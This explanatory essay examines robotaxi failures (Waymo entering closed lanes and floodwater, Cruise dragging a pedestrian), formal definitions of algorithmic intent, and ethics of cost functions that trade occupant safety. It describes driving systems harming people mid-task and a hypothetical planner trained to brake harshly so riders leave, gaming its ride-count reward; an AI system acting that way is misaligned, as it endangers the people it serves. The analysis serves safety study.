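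Slade's account fits Waymo's explanation quite well. He was most frightened by the car speeding up as the danger grew. The planner may have calculated that the risk was falling, because the merging traffic was no longer in the way and the lane ahead was empty.

Slade posted about the ride on 19 May, the day after the seven Bay Area events, and a second video he posted showed that a remote operator had taken over the car before the trouble began, according to SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026). In its filing, Waymo attributes the events to the driving system and does not mention a remote operator. If a remote operator's instruction contributed to the decision, the system was not solely responsible for it.

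### Water the car had detected

The hypothetical robotaxi in the stop-button example mistook floodwater for wet asphalt. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car detected floodwater but still drove into it.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how a Waymo robotaxi on a road with a 40 mph limit detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". This happened in San Antonio during extreme weather, with nobody aboard and no injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). Four days later, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles that might slow for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop.

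Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank, so any account of what the system weighed is partly a guess. One plausible account starts from the fact that most water on a road is shallow, while stopping in a fast lane invites a collision from behind. Let *p* be the estimated chance that the water is too deep, *L* the cost of driving into deep water, and *S* the cost of stopping. A planner that minimises expected cost drives on when

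$$pL < S, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p < \frac{S}{L}$$

If *L* is 100 and stopping carries a loss of 1 on a quiet street and 5 on a fast road, the planner stops on the street when *p* is above 1%, but on the fast road only above 5%. With an estimate of 3%, the car would stop on the street but keep driving on the fast road. This would explain why Waymo limited the defect to "higher speed roadways". If the true chance after hours of heavy rain was 30%, the expected loss from continuing on the fast road was 30, six times the loss from stopping.

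Slowing down suits only shallow water, where it prevents a skid, although it looks like a sensible compromise. In deep water, the car still drives in, a little later. Slowing would help if the car used the extra time to examine the water and was prepared to stop.

Waymo's first remedy did not change this decision. On the day of the incident, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. According to SFist, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas later that month because of extreme weather and because its cars were driving into flooded areas.

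### Evidence that did not last

A driving system can also detect something important and then fail to retain it. Waymo reported such a case in a November 2026 recall concerning police officers who direct traffic by hand. In May, one of its cars correctly recognised an officer's signal to stop and halted at the line, but crossing vehicles then hid the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove off without his permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the filings. Driving through would have been reasonable if nobody had told the car to wait, but Waymo found that its software did not reliably retain a signal once the person giving it was out of sight.

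The most serious example is from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. Cruise later hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes of what followed. The car had accurately detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle until the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

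Carrier Management (2024) reported that the car could not have predicted the first collision and slowed only marginally before it hit the woman. Its left wheel ran over her, and it stopped. Most of her body was now outside the view of the lidar sensor that detected objects. The software classified the impact as a collision from the side, and it was programmed to respond to such collisions by pulling over to the kerb. The car therefore drove on for about 20 feet at 7.7 mph, dragging her underneath.

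Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes two further contributing errors. The car miscalculated its position and did not register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. A camera on its left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them as a person.

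Exponent found nothing wrong with the car's sensors or maintenance, so this was not a malfunction like a corroded connector. The error in the car's estimate of its position comes closer, since a component produced a plainly false output. But the decision to move followed from the false inference about the impact. A careful driver whose car was bumped from the side would pull over, but stopping in place would have been safer here because the car had no location for the pedestrian.

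California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and said one reason was that the company had not disclosed that the car dragged the woman. According to Koopman (2024), many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

### Why a rider might suspect a hacker

In mid-December 2024, a Waymo car taking Mike Johns, a technology entrepreneur from Los Angeles, to catch a flight began driving in circles around a parking lot in the Phoenix area. Johns filmed his call to customer support, in which he asked, "Has this been hacked? What's going on?" and wondered whether somebody was playing a joke on him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport* (2025).

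Waymo said the episode delayed Johns by about five minutes and that it had since fixed a software glitch. The support worker mentioned a "routing issue", according to Fox LA's *Waymo passenger almost misses flight after car drives in circles*. Johns suspected the airport's layout had confused the car. But Gizmodo's *LA Man Says He Almost Missed His Flight* reported that the cause was still unclear, so the circling may have been a wrong decision or an ordinary bug.

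His suspicion was understandable. People expect a broken machine to stall or shut down, but this one steered smoothly round the same loop again and again. Skilled driving towards a pointless destination suggests that somebody chose the destination, and a passenger can't see the map error or bad prediction that would explain it. Slade's car also looked purposeful, since by his account it swerved around trucks and sped away from the police.

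Both men were also unable to intervene. Johns said that he couldn't get out, and the support worker seemed to have trouble stopping the car. According to ABC13's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025), Johns considered climbing into the driver's seat if the car reached a tenth loop, but doubted that he could take control. Slade told CBS News that "no one was picking up" during the drive and that he and his fiancée felt completely helpless. A support worker came on the line only after the car had stopped. A car under a hijacker's control would be similarly unresponsive to its passengers.

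Johns thought of a human prankster or hacker, while Slade said that the car "freaked out", which describes panic. In these accounts, neither man accused the car itself of wanting to hurt him. Both were guessing at a cause from the car's movements. Passengers do not have the recorded data needed to tell a wrong decision from a bug or an intrusion.

### Repairs that did not hold

Waymo's June update was supposed to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the company's next filing, reported that eight cars entered such lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026. Some crews had closed the lanes with cones, others with patrol cars or work vehicles. Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November, but three more cars drove into coned-off work zones on 9 November.

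California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway service across the country and on 19 November filed recall 26E086. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, including those with the sixth-generation system, which the June recall had left out. No collisions or injuries occurred in the closed-lane events, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, and Waymo was still working on a remedy.

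The school-bus fix is also in doubt. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether Waymo's 2025 update had failed, after the company's cars passed stopped school buses many more times. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

Wrong decisions are hard to fix because they depend on a particular combination of scene and priorities. Engineers can correct the combinations they have seen, but the next road crew may close a lane in a different way. Going round a stopped vehicle is often right in a city, but on 6 November, highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 were holding back traffic while they cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how a Waymo car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars until officers closed the gap.

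A repair can also create the opposite mistake. If engineers make the penalty for crossing cones very high, the car may stay stopped when a police officer waves it through them. A car that always prioritizes staying behind a school bus may block the bus. Fixing a failed connector involves no such trade-off, because corrosion has no benefit.

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman objects to the company's quick fixes, asking why Waymo did not treat them as recalls from the start and whether it reports them to the regulator at all. There is a case for acting first. Waymo began updating its cars for the school-bus problem almost a month before it decided on a recall, and waiting for the paperwork would have exposed more children to the risk. But several of the quick fixes did not work, and outsiders can judge whether a fix has worked only if they know it exists.

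### What the wrong decisions have in common

In each of these cases, the car was doing something its makers had good reason to want. It was clearing the way for a bus, avoiding merging traffic, continuing through a junction or getting to the kerb after a collision. These are good driving habits in most situations, and they are needed so often that a system without them would be nearly useless. Wrong decisions are therefore hard to find in testing, because the same behaviour passes many tests before the car meets a situation it doesn't suit.

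The system usually had some of the information it needed. It had detected the floodwater, the school bus, the officer's signal and, briefly, the pedestrian's legs, but it gave this evidence too little weight or lost it too soon. The Phoenix closures are an exception, because the cars did not recognise the construction zones at all. After the mistake, the cars generally kept steering and controlling their speed competently, so a monitor that looks for broken parts would have found no fault.

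The mistakes also came in clusters. Five cars entered closed construction zones in Phoenix on one day, and seven did so in the Bay Area on another. Waymo told SFist that its vehicles safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, which suggests that failures are very rare on average. But cars with the same software tend to make the same choice in the same conditions, so one car's wrong decision can indicate a problem across the whole fleet, unlike a fault such as a corroded connector.

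Finally, none of the goals required anyone to get hurt. The reasons for Slade's car to enter the closed lane did not depend on workers being there, and the Cruise car would have headed for the kerb even if nobody had been underneath it. The danger to people had too little influence on what these cars did, and there is no sign that it made them more likely to act as they did.

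## What it would mean for a car to intend harm

A rough test of intent is to ask whether Waymo's cars would still have entered the closed freeway lanes if nobody had been working there. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to make this test exact, and their versions give different results for some fairly ordinary driving software.

### The law's four grades

Much of American criminal law uses four grades of blame from the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted for states to adapt. England's *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022) reviews twenty-five states whose provisions the Code influenced. New Hampshire's *General Requirements of Culpability*, for example, lists the same four grades.

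Suppose a man is driving with one passenger and she gets hurt. He acted *purposely* if hurting her was his "conscious object", as when he steered into a wall to injure her. He acted *knowingly* if he was aware that his driving was practically certain to injure her, whatever else he was trying to do. He acted *recklessly* if he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, say by overtaking on a blind bend. He acted *negligently* if he should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't, perhaps because he never looked at his bald tyres. These grades run from highest to lowest, and proof of one also satisfies a requirement for any below it.

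The two lower grades depend on what a law-abiding or reasonable person would have done, and an engineer can't find that standard in the planner's own numbers. Partly for this reason, *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) suggests that it may be harder to stop an algorithm from being reckless than to stop it from intending harm. Automation also makes small risks add up. If a fleet performs a manoeuvre a million times, with a one-in-a-million chance of a crash each time, the chance of at least one crash is about 63%.

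Under the Code, a conditional purpose still counts unless the condition removes the harm. This covers the hypothetical planner that brakes to cause a collision only when a lorry is close behind. Ashton calls the forward-looking version *ulterior intent*. An agent has it now if it is committed to an action in some foreseeable situation and would intend the result when that situation came. A car with fixed software is arguably committed in this way. It could have a harmful intent from the day it left the factory but never encounter the situation that triggers it, so a clean record would be weak evidence that it had no such intent.

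A car cannot be a defendant under the Code, because a "person" in the Code is a human being or, where relevant, a corporation. The grades are still useful here because they distinguish attitudes to harm that the word "deliberate" tends to conflate.

### Means and side effects

An example from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, shows the difference between purpose and knowledge. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) analyses a version of it. A man puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't want to kill the people on board, but he knows they will die if the bomb goes off. The explosion is his *means* of getting the money, and the deaths are a *side effect*.

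People intend their means even when they dislike them. Ashton cites an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official. The law also doesn't excuse the bomber for deaths he causes as a side effect. An English jury may find that he intended them if they were virtually certain and he knew it, which lawyers call *oblique intent*. Under the Model Penal Code, he killed knowingly.

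Philosophers tend to distinguish more sharply between intending an effect and expecting it. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains that an agent can expect a side effect without intending it under Michael Bratman's theory of intention, which the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque formalised as "choice with commitment". The distinction also affects moral judgements. In the trolley problem, someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one man. Most people accept this, but they are less willing to if the side track loops back to the five, so that the trolley stops only because it hits the man.

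Harm that a car's driving system predicts and accepts only as a side effect is therefore *foreseen* rather than deliberate. The no-intent assumption excludes only deliberate harm, so a planner could satisfy it and still, like the bomber, accept foreseen harm to the people on board.

### The intentional stance

The Code's phrase "conscious object" is hard to apply to software, because nobody has shown that a planner is conscious of anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to avoid this problem, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. An observer can apply the laws of physics (the physical stance), assume that the thing will work as its makers designed it (the design stance), or treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and work out what such an agent would do (the intentional stance). Nobody can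 predict a chess computer's next move from its voltages, but a good player can often predict it by assuming that the computer wants to win. Dennett held that if an observer can reliably predict a system's behaviour this way, the system really does have beliefs and desires.

The obvious objection is that too many things would then have aims. A thermostat would "want" the room to be at 20 degrees. Dennett himself raised the case of a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is, and replied that describing it this way adds nothing to what we could already predict about a heavy piece of furniture.

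This reply is a good one, but it requires an aim ascribed to a car to predict how the car would behave in different circumstances, as well as fit what it did. Mike Johns's Waymo circled as if somebody wanted him to miss his flight. That aim would explain the circling, but so would a routing error. To choose between the two explanations, one would have to know what the car would have done if he'd had no flight to catch.

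### A test that several definitions share

The formal definitions build on this idea. In plain words, the test is whether the system would have acted differently if its action had not brought about the outcome. If it would have, the outcome was at least part of its reason for acting.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe the agent's situation with a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations for how each affects the others. They add probabilities for the circumstances the agent might be in and a utility *U* that measures how good each result is for it. Suppose the agent takes action *a*. It intends to affect a variable *O* if

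$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] \;\le\; \max_{a'} \, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a',\ O \text{ fixed as it would be under } a]$$

The left side is what the agent expects from the action it took, *a*. The right side is the most it could expect from an alternative *a′* if *O* turned out just as it would have under *a*. When the inequality holds, the agent no longer has a reason to prefer *a*, so *O* was its reason. *O* can also be a set of variables, but the set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies the inequality. Otherwise, any bystander's misfortune could be added to the set and counted as intended.

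To intend a particular outcome, such as a patient's recovery, the agent must also consider it possible and expect at least as much utility from it as from any other possible value of *O*. Under this condition, a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation did not intend his death, though she did mean to affect whether he lived.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the inequality but replace the clause about the best outcome with one about the specific outcomes, in specific circumstances, that gave the agent its reason to act. In one example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. They also prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, in its own model of the world, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome.

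Ward and colleagues' second definition needs no access to the agent's beliefs. An observer fixes the outcome in advance and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes this approach as "behavioral rather than mentalistic". The definition again raises the worry that intent is too easy to ascribe, and Ward and colleagues accept that "a very broad range of systems" may count as having intent under it. They think it suits systems better the more closely they resemble utility-maximising agents.

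The test can also give the wrong answer. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But the added sentence, which was supposed to change only whether the translation would teach him, probably changed something else. GPT-4 may have recognised the explosive only when that sentence named it, or the sentence may have made it weigh harmlessness more heavily.

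Ashton instead starts from legal precedent. An agent directly intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe or infer the result, could foresee that its action might cause the result, and aimed at it. The aim can be explicit or "implicit". An agent has an implicit aim whenever it could have done something it estimated was less likely to cause the result.

### Three ways to deal with a lorry

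Suppose a car comes up behind a slow lorry and its planner is choosing between three manoeuvres. It adds the travel time *t* in seconds to a penalty for the crash probability *p*:

$$J = t + 10{,}000{,}000\,p$$

A certain crash is therefore as bad as a delay of ten million seconds, or about 116 days. The figures are invented.

| Manoeuvre | Travel time (s) | Crashes per million attempts | Cost with crash penalty | Cost with insurance credit |
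|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep well back | 600 | 1 | 610 | 590 |
| Overtake | 570 | 3 | **600** | 540 |
| Follow closely | 598 | 50 | 1,098 | **98** |

With the crash penalty, the planner overtakes, tripling the risk to its passengers compared with keeping back, to save half a minute. It does not intend to crash, because it would still overtake if doing so caused no crashes, at a cost of 570. It would also still overtake if the other options led to the same crashes as overtaking, since keeping back would then cost 630 and following closely 628. The planner does intend to arrive early, because if keeping back also took 570 seconds, it would cost 580 and the planner would switch to it.

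If we replace the crash penalty in the second term with a subtraction of ten million times the probability of an insurance payout, which comes if and only if the car crashes, the costs become those in the last column, and the planner follows the lorry closely. If the same payouts came when it overtook, overtaking would cost 570 − 500 = 70, less than 98, and the planner would overtake. So it intends the payout. The same calculation works for the crashes that produce the payouts, so the crash is its means of getting the payout.

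The planner intends the crash on every one of a million such journeys, even though 999,950 of them end without one. Ashton borrows the example of an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss, but who still intends to kill. If unlikely results could never count as intended, people could try to cause harm by unlikely means and go unpunished.

Adding a second insurer shows why the definitions need sets of outcomes. With two identical payouts, following closely costs 598 − 1,000 = −402. If the planner were guaranteed one payout when it overtakes, overtaking would still cost 40, so it would keep following closely. By the simple test, it therefore intends neither payout. If it were guaranteed both, overtaking would cost −430, and it would switch. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, like that of Ward and colleagues, an agent can therefore intend each payout as part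 of the pair.

The passengers would care whether the planner also intends their injuries. The insurer pays for a crash, and injuries add nothing to the payout. If the model has separate variables for the crash and the injuries, the planner intends the crash but not the injuries. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the same result in the looped trolley problem, where the person who pulls the lever intends the trolley to hit the man but not to kill him. If the model has a single variable for the hit and the death, the person intends the death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest that a single variable is appropriate if the agent can't imagine the man being hit without dying.

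This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to certify a car as free of harmful intent, because an engineer could get the desired answer by splitting a variable in the model. Ashton's definition of oblique intent could avoid this problem. It counts a side effect as intended if its probability, given that the agent gets what it directly intends, exceeds some threshold close to 1. The owner of a bomb with a 1.5% chance of exploding therefore still intends to kill if an explosion would almost certainly kill someone. For a car, it seems safer to treat a collision that would probably injure people as harm in itself, however the engineer draws the model.

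Ashton's clause on implicit aims creates the opposite problem. Under this clause, the first planner, the one with the crash penalty, directly intended to crash, because it had alternatives, it estimated the chance of a crash, and by its own estimate keeping back was safer. Ashton defends the clause with the example of someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head and can hardly deny meaning harm. That example is persuasive because the harm is nearly certain, but the clause doesn't require near certainty. Almost every manoeuvre on a road has a slightly safer alternative, and Ashton concedes that a very safe vehicle might otherwise "decide to never leave the garage".

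### A planner that ignores its occupants

If engineers delete the second term, the planner minimises only travel time. With the figures above, it overtakes, as the careful planner did. If heavy rain raises the risk of overtaking to 2,000 crashes per million and the other figures stay the same, the careful planner keeps back because its total for overtaking rises to 20,570, but the indifferent planner still overtakes.

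The car would make the same choice if overtaking were perfectly safe, so it does not intend to crash under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition or Ward and colleagues'. A human who drove like this would probably be reckless if he knew of the risk, and negligent if he had never thought about it. Under Ashton's definition, the answer depends on whether the car estimates the risk. If it calculates the risk of 2,000 in a million and the planner disregards it, the car intends the crash. If nothing in the car estimates the risk of a crash, the crash is unforeseen and therefore unintended. It's odd that installing a risk estimator should make the crash intentional, although the law treats human knowledge in a similar way.

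In the rain, the insurance planner also overtakes, since that is now the likeliest way to crash. The two cars behave identically and only one of them intends the result. This causes trouble for measures that rely on actions alone. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, define an *intention quotient*

$$\rho = \frac{P - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

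where *P* is the probability of the event under the car's actual policy, and the other two are the lowest and highest probabilities that any reasonable policy would give. If the three manoeuvres are the only policies, both planners score 1 in the rain, the maximum. On a dry road, the indifferent planner overtakes and scores (3 − 1)/(50 − 1), or about 0.04, while the insurance planner still scores 1.

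Cano Córdoba and colleagues expect this kind of ambiguity and compare the original event with altered versions of it, asking, for example, what would have happened if road conditions had been different. They draw no conclusion when the car had little influence over the event, as measured by the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities. Here that gap is at most 0.002, probably too small for a verdict on either planner. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports a similar study of a collision with a pedestrian, in which the original event gave too little evidence and the method found signs of intent only after generating altered scenarios.

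### A sign error

Suppose an engineer types a minus where the crash penalty should have a plus:

$$J = t - 10{,}000{,}000\,p$$

The costs are now the same as in the insurance column, and the planner follows the lorry closely. It would overtake if overtaking produced as many crashes. Under every definition, this planner intends to crash, and here the crash is its final goal rather than a means to a payout.

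If a typing error makes a car's planner favour crashes, the planner will look for the available manoeuvre most likely to cause one, and will find another if somebody blocks the first. This behaviour originates in a bug, but that doesn't make the passenger any safer.

An error elsewhere in the software can produce the same driving without the intent. Suppose the cost function is correct but the risk estimator wrongly assigns zero risk to following closely. Following closely then has a cost of 598, slightly lower than the 600 for overtaking, so this car also tailgates the lorry. But in its model of the world the manoeuvre never leads to a crash, so it can't be aiming at one. Both formal papers discuss a similar human case devised by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man on his way to murder his uncle is so nervous that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to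 be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

### A planner that brakes to empty its seats

Finally, suppose a company trains its robotaxis to complete as many rides per hour as possible, and a ride counts as complete when the rider gets out. Some riders leave early if the car brakes harshly, so training produces a planner that brakes harshly. Whether this would happen in practice is a separate question.

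Before concluding that the car brakes hard because it wants people to leave, researchers can test it with a rider who has already asked to get out at the next corner. If it brakes gently for her, it was probably braking hard to make riders leave. If it brakes just as hard, the braking may only be a habit that happened to earn rewards in training.

In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, did change course for the coin, so it did intend to get it. By the same reasoning, two robotaxis could brake equally hard in normal service, and only one of them might intend to make its riders get out.

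Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is difficult to apply here because it requires the agent's own probabilities and utilities, and some trained systems never explicitly predict the results of their actions. Even with a full model, their clause about the best outcome could give a strange result. The best outcome for this planner might be that a rider gets out at once because she has forgotten her keys, which braking can't influence. If the model includes that outcome, it becomes the one the planner intends, and a rider leaving halfway out of fear does not count as intended. Ward and colleagues criticise the clause for this kind of error, and their own definition avoids it.

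The definitions also leave open what counts as harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a counterfactual account, in which a decision harms someone if she would have been better off without it. On this account, an emergency stop that bruises a rider but saves her from a collision is not harmful, but the same stop on an empty road, made to get her out of the car, is. In the second case, whether the bruise is deliberate depends on why riders leave. If they leave because the braking frightens them, the planner is using their fear and the bruise is a side effect, but if only injured riders leave, the planner needs the injury to get them out, so the injury is deliberate.

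## Objectives that accept or reward harm to occupants

Nobody had programmed the planner to frighten anyone when it braked to empty its seats. But people can also write harm to occupants into a driving system without malice, either openly, by deciding that a car should sometimes sacrifice its occupants to save others, or by mistake, by training the system on a reward that treats a crash as a small loss.

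### What people approve and what they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents about cars that sacrifice their passengers. The researchers recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, paid them 25 cents each and excluded the 10% or so who failed an attention check.

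In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, it averaged 23% when the sacrifice would save only one. People rated the sacrifice as less moral when they imagined a family member in the car, but the rating stayed above the middle of the scale.

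Respondents were reluctant to buy a car that would sacrifice them to save others. In the third survey, they rated their likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and a relative to minimise casualties at a median of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers regardless of the harm to pedestrians. In the fourth, respondents divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that killed its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points when they judged morality, 50 when they chose for other people's cars, and 33 when they chose for a car they would buy.

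Respondents also disliked the idea of a government requiring every car to follow the same rule. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of considering a purchase was 59 without such a law and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevents, by delaying cars that are safer in every other respect. Suppose automated cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year and a sacrifice rule would prevent another 20. If the rule delayed the cars by one day, about 27 people would die whom the cars would have saved, which is more than the rule would save in a year.

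That argument depends on people behaving as they said they would. The surveys described crashes whose outcomes were known for certain, and respondents had no such car to buy. Bonnefon and colleagues expected opinion to shift, and *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) also cautions against drawing early conclusions from such surveys. The question about buying also doesn't apply well to robotaxis, because the company chooses the software and riders choose one trip at a time.

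According to Motor Authority, the magazine Car and Driver reported on 7 October 2016 that Mercedes-Benz's self-driving cars would always put their occupants first, citing Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes safety manager. A week later, Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, reported that the cars would do so even if pedestrians died.

Von Hugo's quoted advice to "save the one in the car" was more limited, because it applied to a case where the only certainty is that the car can prevent one death. This is partly an argument about uncertainty. A car may be able to predict fairly well how its own structure will protect the people inside, but much less well what a swerve will do to people outside.

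Daimler, then the parent company, disowned the remark. In a statement printed in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, it said that the magazine had misquoted him and that Daimler had made no decision in favour of occupants. It added that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives, and that choosing one person over another is illegal in Germany. Daimler didn't say what the cars would do when they couldn't stop in time, although their software would still determine where they went.

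### Germany's rules for unavoidable crashes

The German government had by then appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) to work out an official answer. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen.

Under the commission's twenty rules, designers should first use every technical means to keep such dilemmas from arising. If a crash is unavoidable, the car must accept damage to property or animals rather than injury to people. It must not choose victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and it must not "offset" victims against one another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

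The commission distinguishes reducing the number of injuries from offsetting victims by comparing injury reduction to vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, so vaccination is in everyone's interest, including theirs. Similarly, a rule that minimises casualties could be justified if it lowered the risk to every road user equally.

A rule that sacrifices occupants would not easily meet this condition. Someone who rides and walks equally often might gain from it, because she is sometimes the passenger and sometimes one of the ten pedestrians, but someone who rides everywhere takes on the extra risk and gets little of the protection. The commission rejected any duty to sacrifice oneself for others, "even if this is the only way to save other people", but could not agree on what a car should do when several lives are already in danger and it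 can save only some of them.

The commission gives the example of a car on a hillside road that detects children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff. If the car drives itself over, a programmer has made that choice for the driver, which the commission considered a threat to the driver's autonomy. So the rules do not require the car to go over the cliff, but they forbid those who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who did not create them. The commission concluded that no program could settle such cases beyond ethical doubt.

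An engineer still has to program some response. Braking as hard as possible without leaving the road probably fits the rules best, although the car might still kill the children. The commission's advice about prevention is more useful here, because a car that takes blind bends slowly enough can stop in time.

Bird & Bird's *Ethics Committee of German Federal Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure publishes guidance* (2017) reports that a new Road Traffic Act on automated driving took effect on 21 June 2017, the day after the commission published its report. The Act therefore can't have been a response to the report, but the cabinet adopted an action plan to implement the commission's rules, according to Traffic Technology Today.

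### Small risks on ordinary roads

Von Hugo's other reply was that these dilemmas will be rare, and that 99% of his engineers' work went into preventing them. Loro (2016), in *Macabre Ethical Dilemmas*, agrees that they are probably uncommon, but argues that driving involves ethical choices even when a car faces no dilemma. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, a fast car may have to hit either her or an oncoming vehicle, whereas a slower one could have braked in time. Whoever chose the speed had already decided how much risk to impose on her and the passengers.

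A more useful question is how a planner distributes small risks on every trip. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that does this explicitly. For each trajectory the car could follow, the planner estimates each nearby road user's risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause them, on a scale from 0 to 1. Harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision would change a person's speed. If an 1,800 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist undergoes 95% of the total change in speed.

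The planner then adds up four terms:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

*J_B* is the average risk across all road users, and *J_E* is the average difference in risk between any two of them. *J_M* reflects the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. *J_R* reduces the weight given to people responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules. The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk, which it may exceed only if it ranks every alternative as worse.

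Suppose a car is passing a cyclist on a narrow road and can leave a small, medium or large gap. A larger gap takes it closer to oncoming traffic. The risks below are invented and given in millionths. The worst possible harm is the same in each case, and nobody is to blame.

| Gap | Occupant's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
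| Medium | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Large | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | **3** |

A planner that minimises only its occupant's risk leaves the small gap. A planner that minimises average risk leaves the medium one. This doubles the occupant's risk but cuts the cyclist's by two-thirds, which most people would probably call fair.

With equal weights, however, the planner chooses the large gap. This is no safer for the cyclist and more dangerous for the occupant, but it makes their risks equal. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. The formula creates the same incentive for any number of road users, *n*, because adding one unit to the lowest risk raises the average by 1/*n* but lowers the average difference by 2/*n*. The occupant will often have the lowest risk because the car's body protects them. Giving equality less than half the weight of average risk removes the incentive.

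Geisslinger and colleagues don't report any levelling down. They tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios, leaving out the responsibility term because the simulated traffic did not react to the car. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than a selfish planner did, while increasing the risk to the car's occupants by a smaller amount. In the simulated accidents, harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under both planners, though there were few accidents to compare. They leave the final weights and the maximum acceptable risk for society to decide.

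Researchers are still looking for better ways to distribute risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between minimising risk from the car's point of view and from that of each of the other road users.

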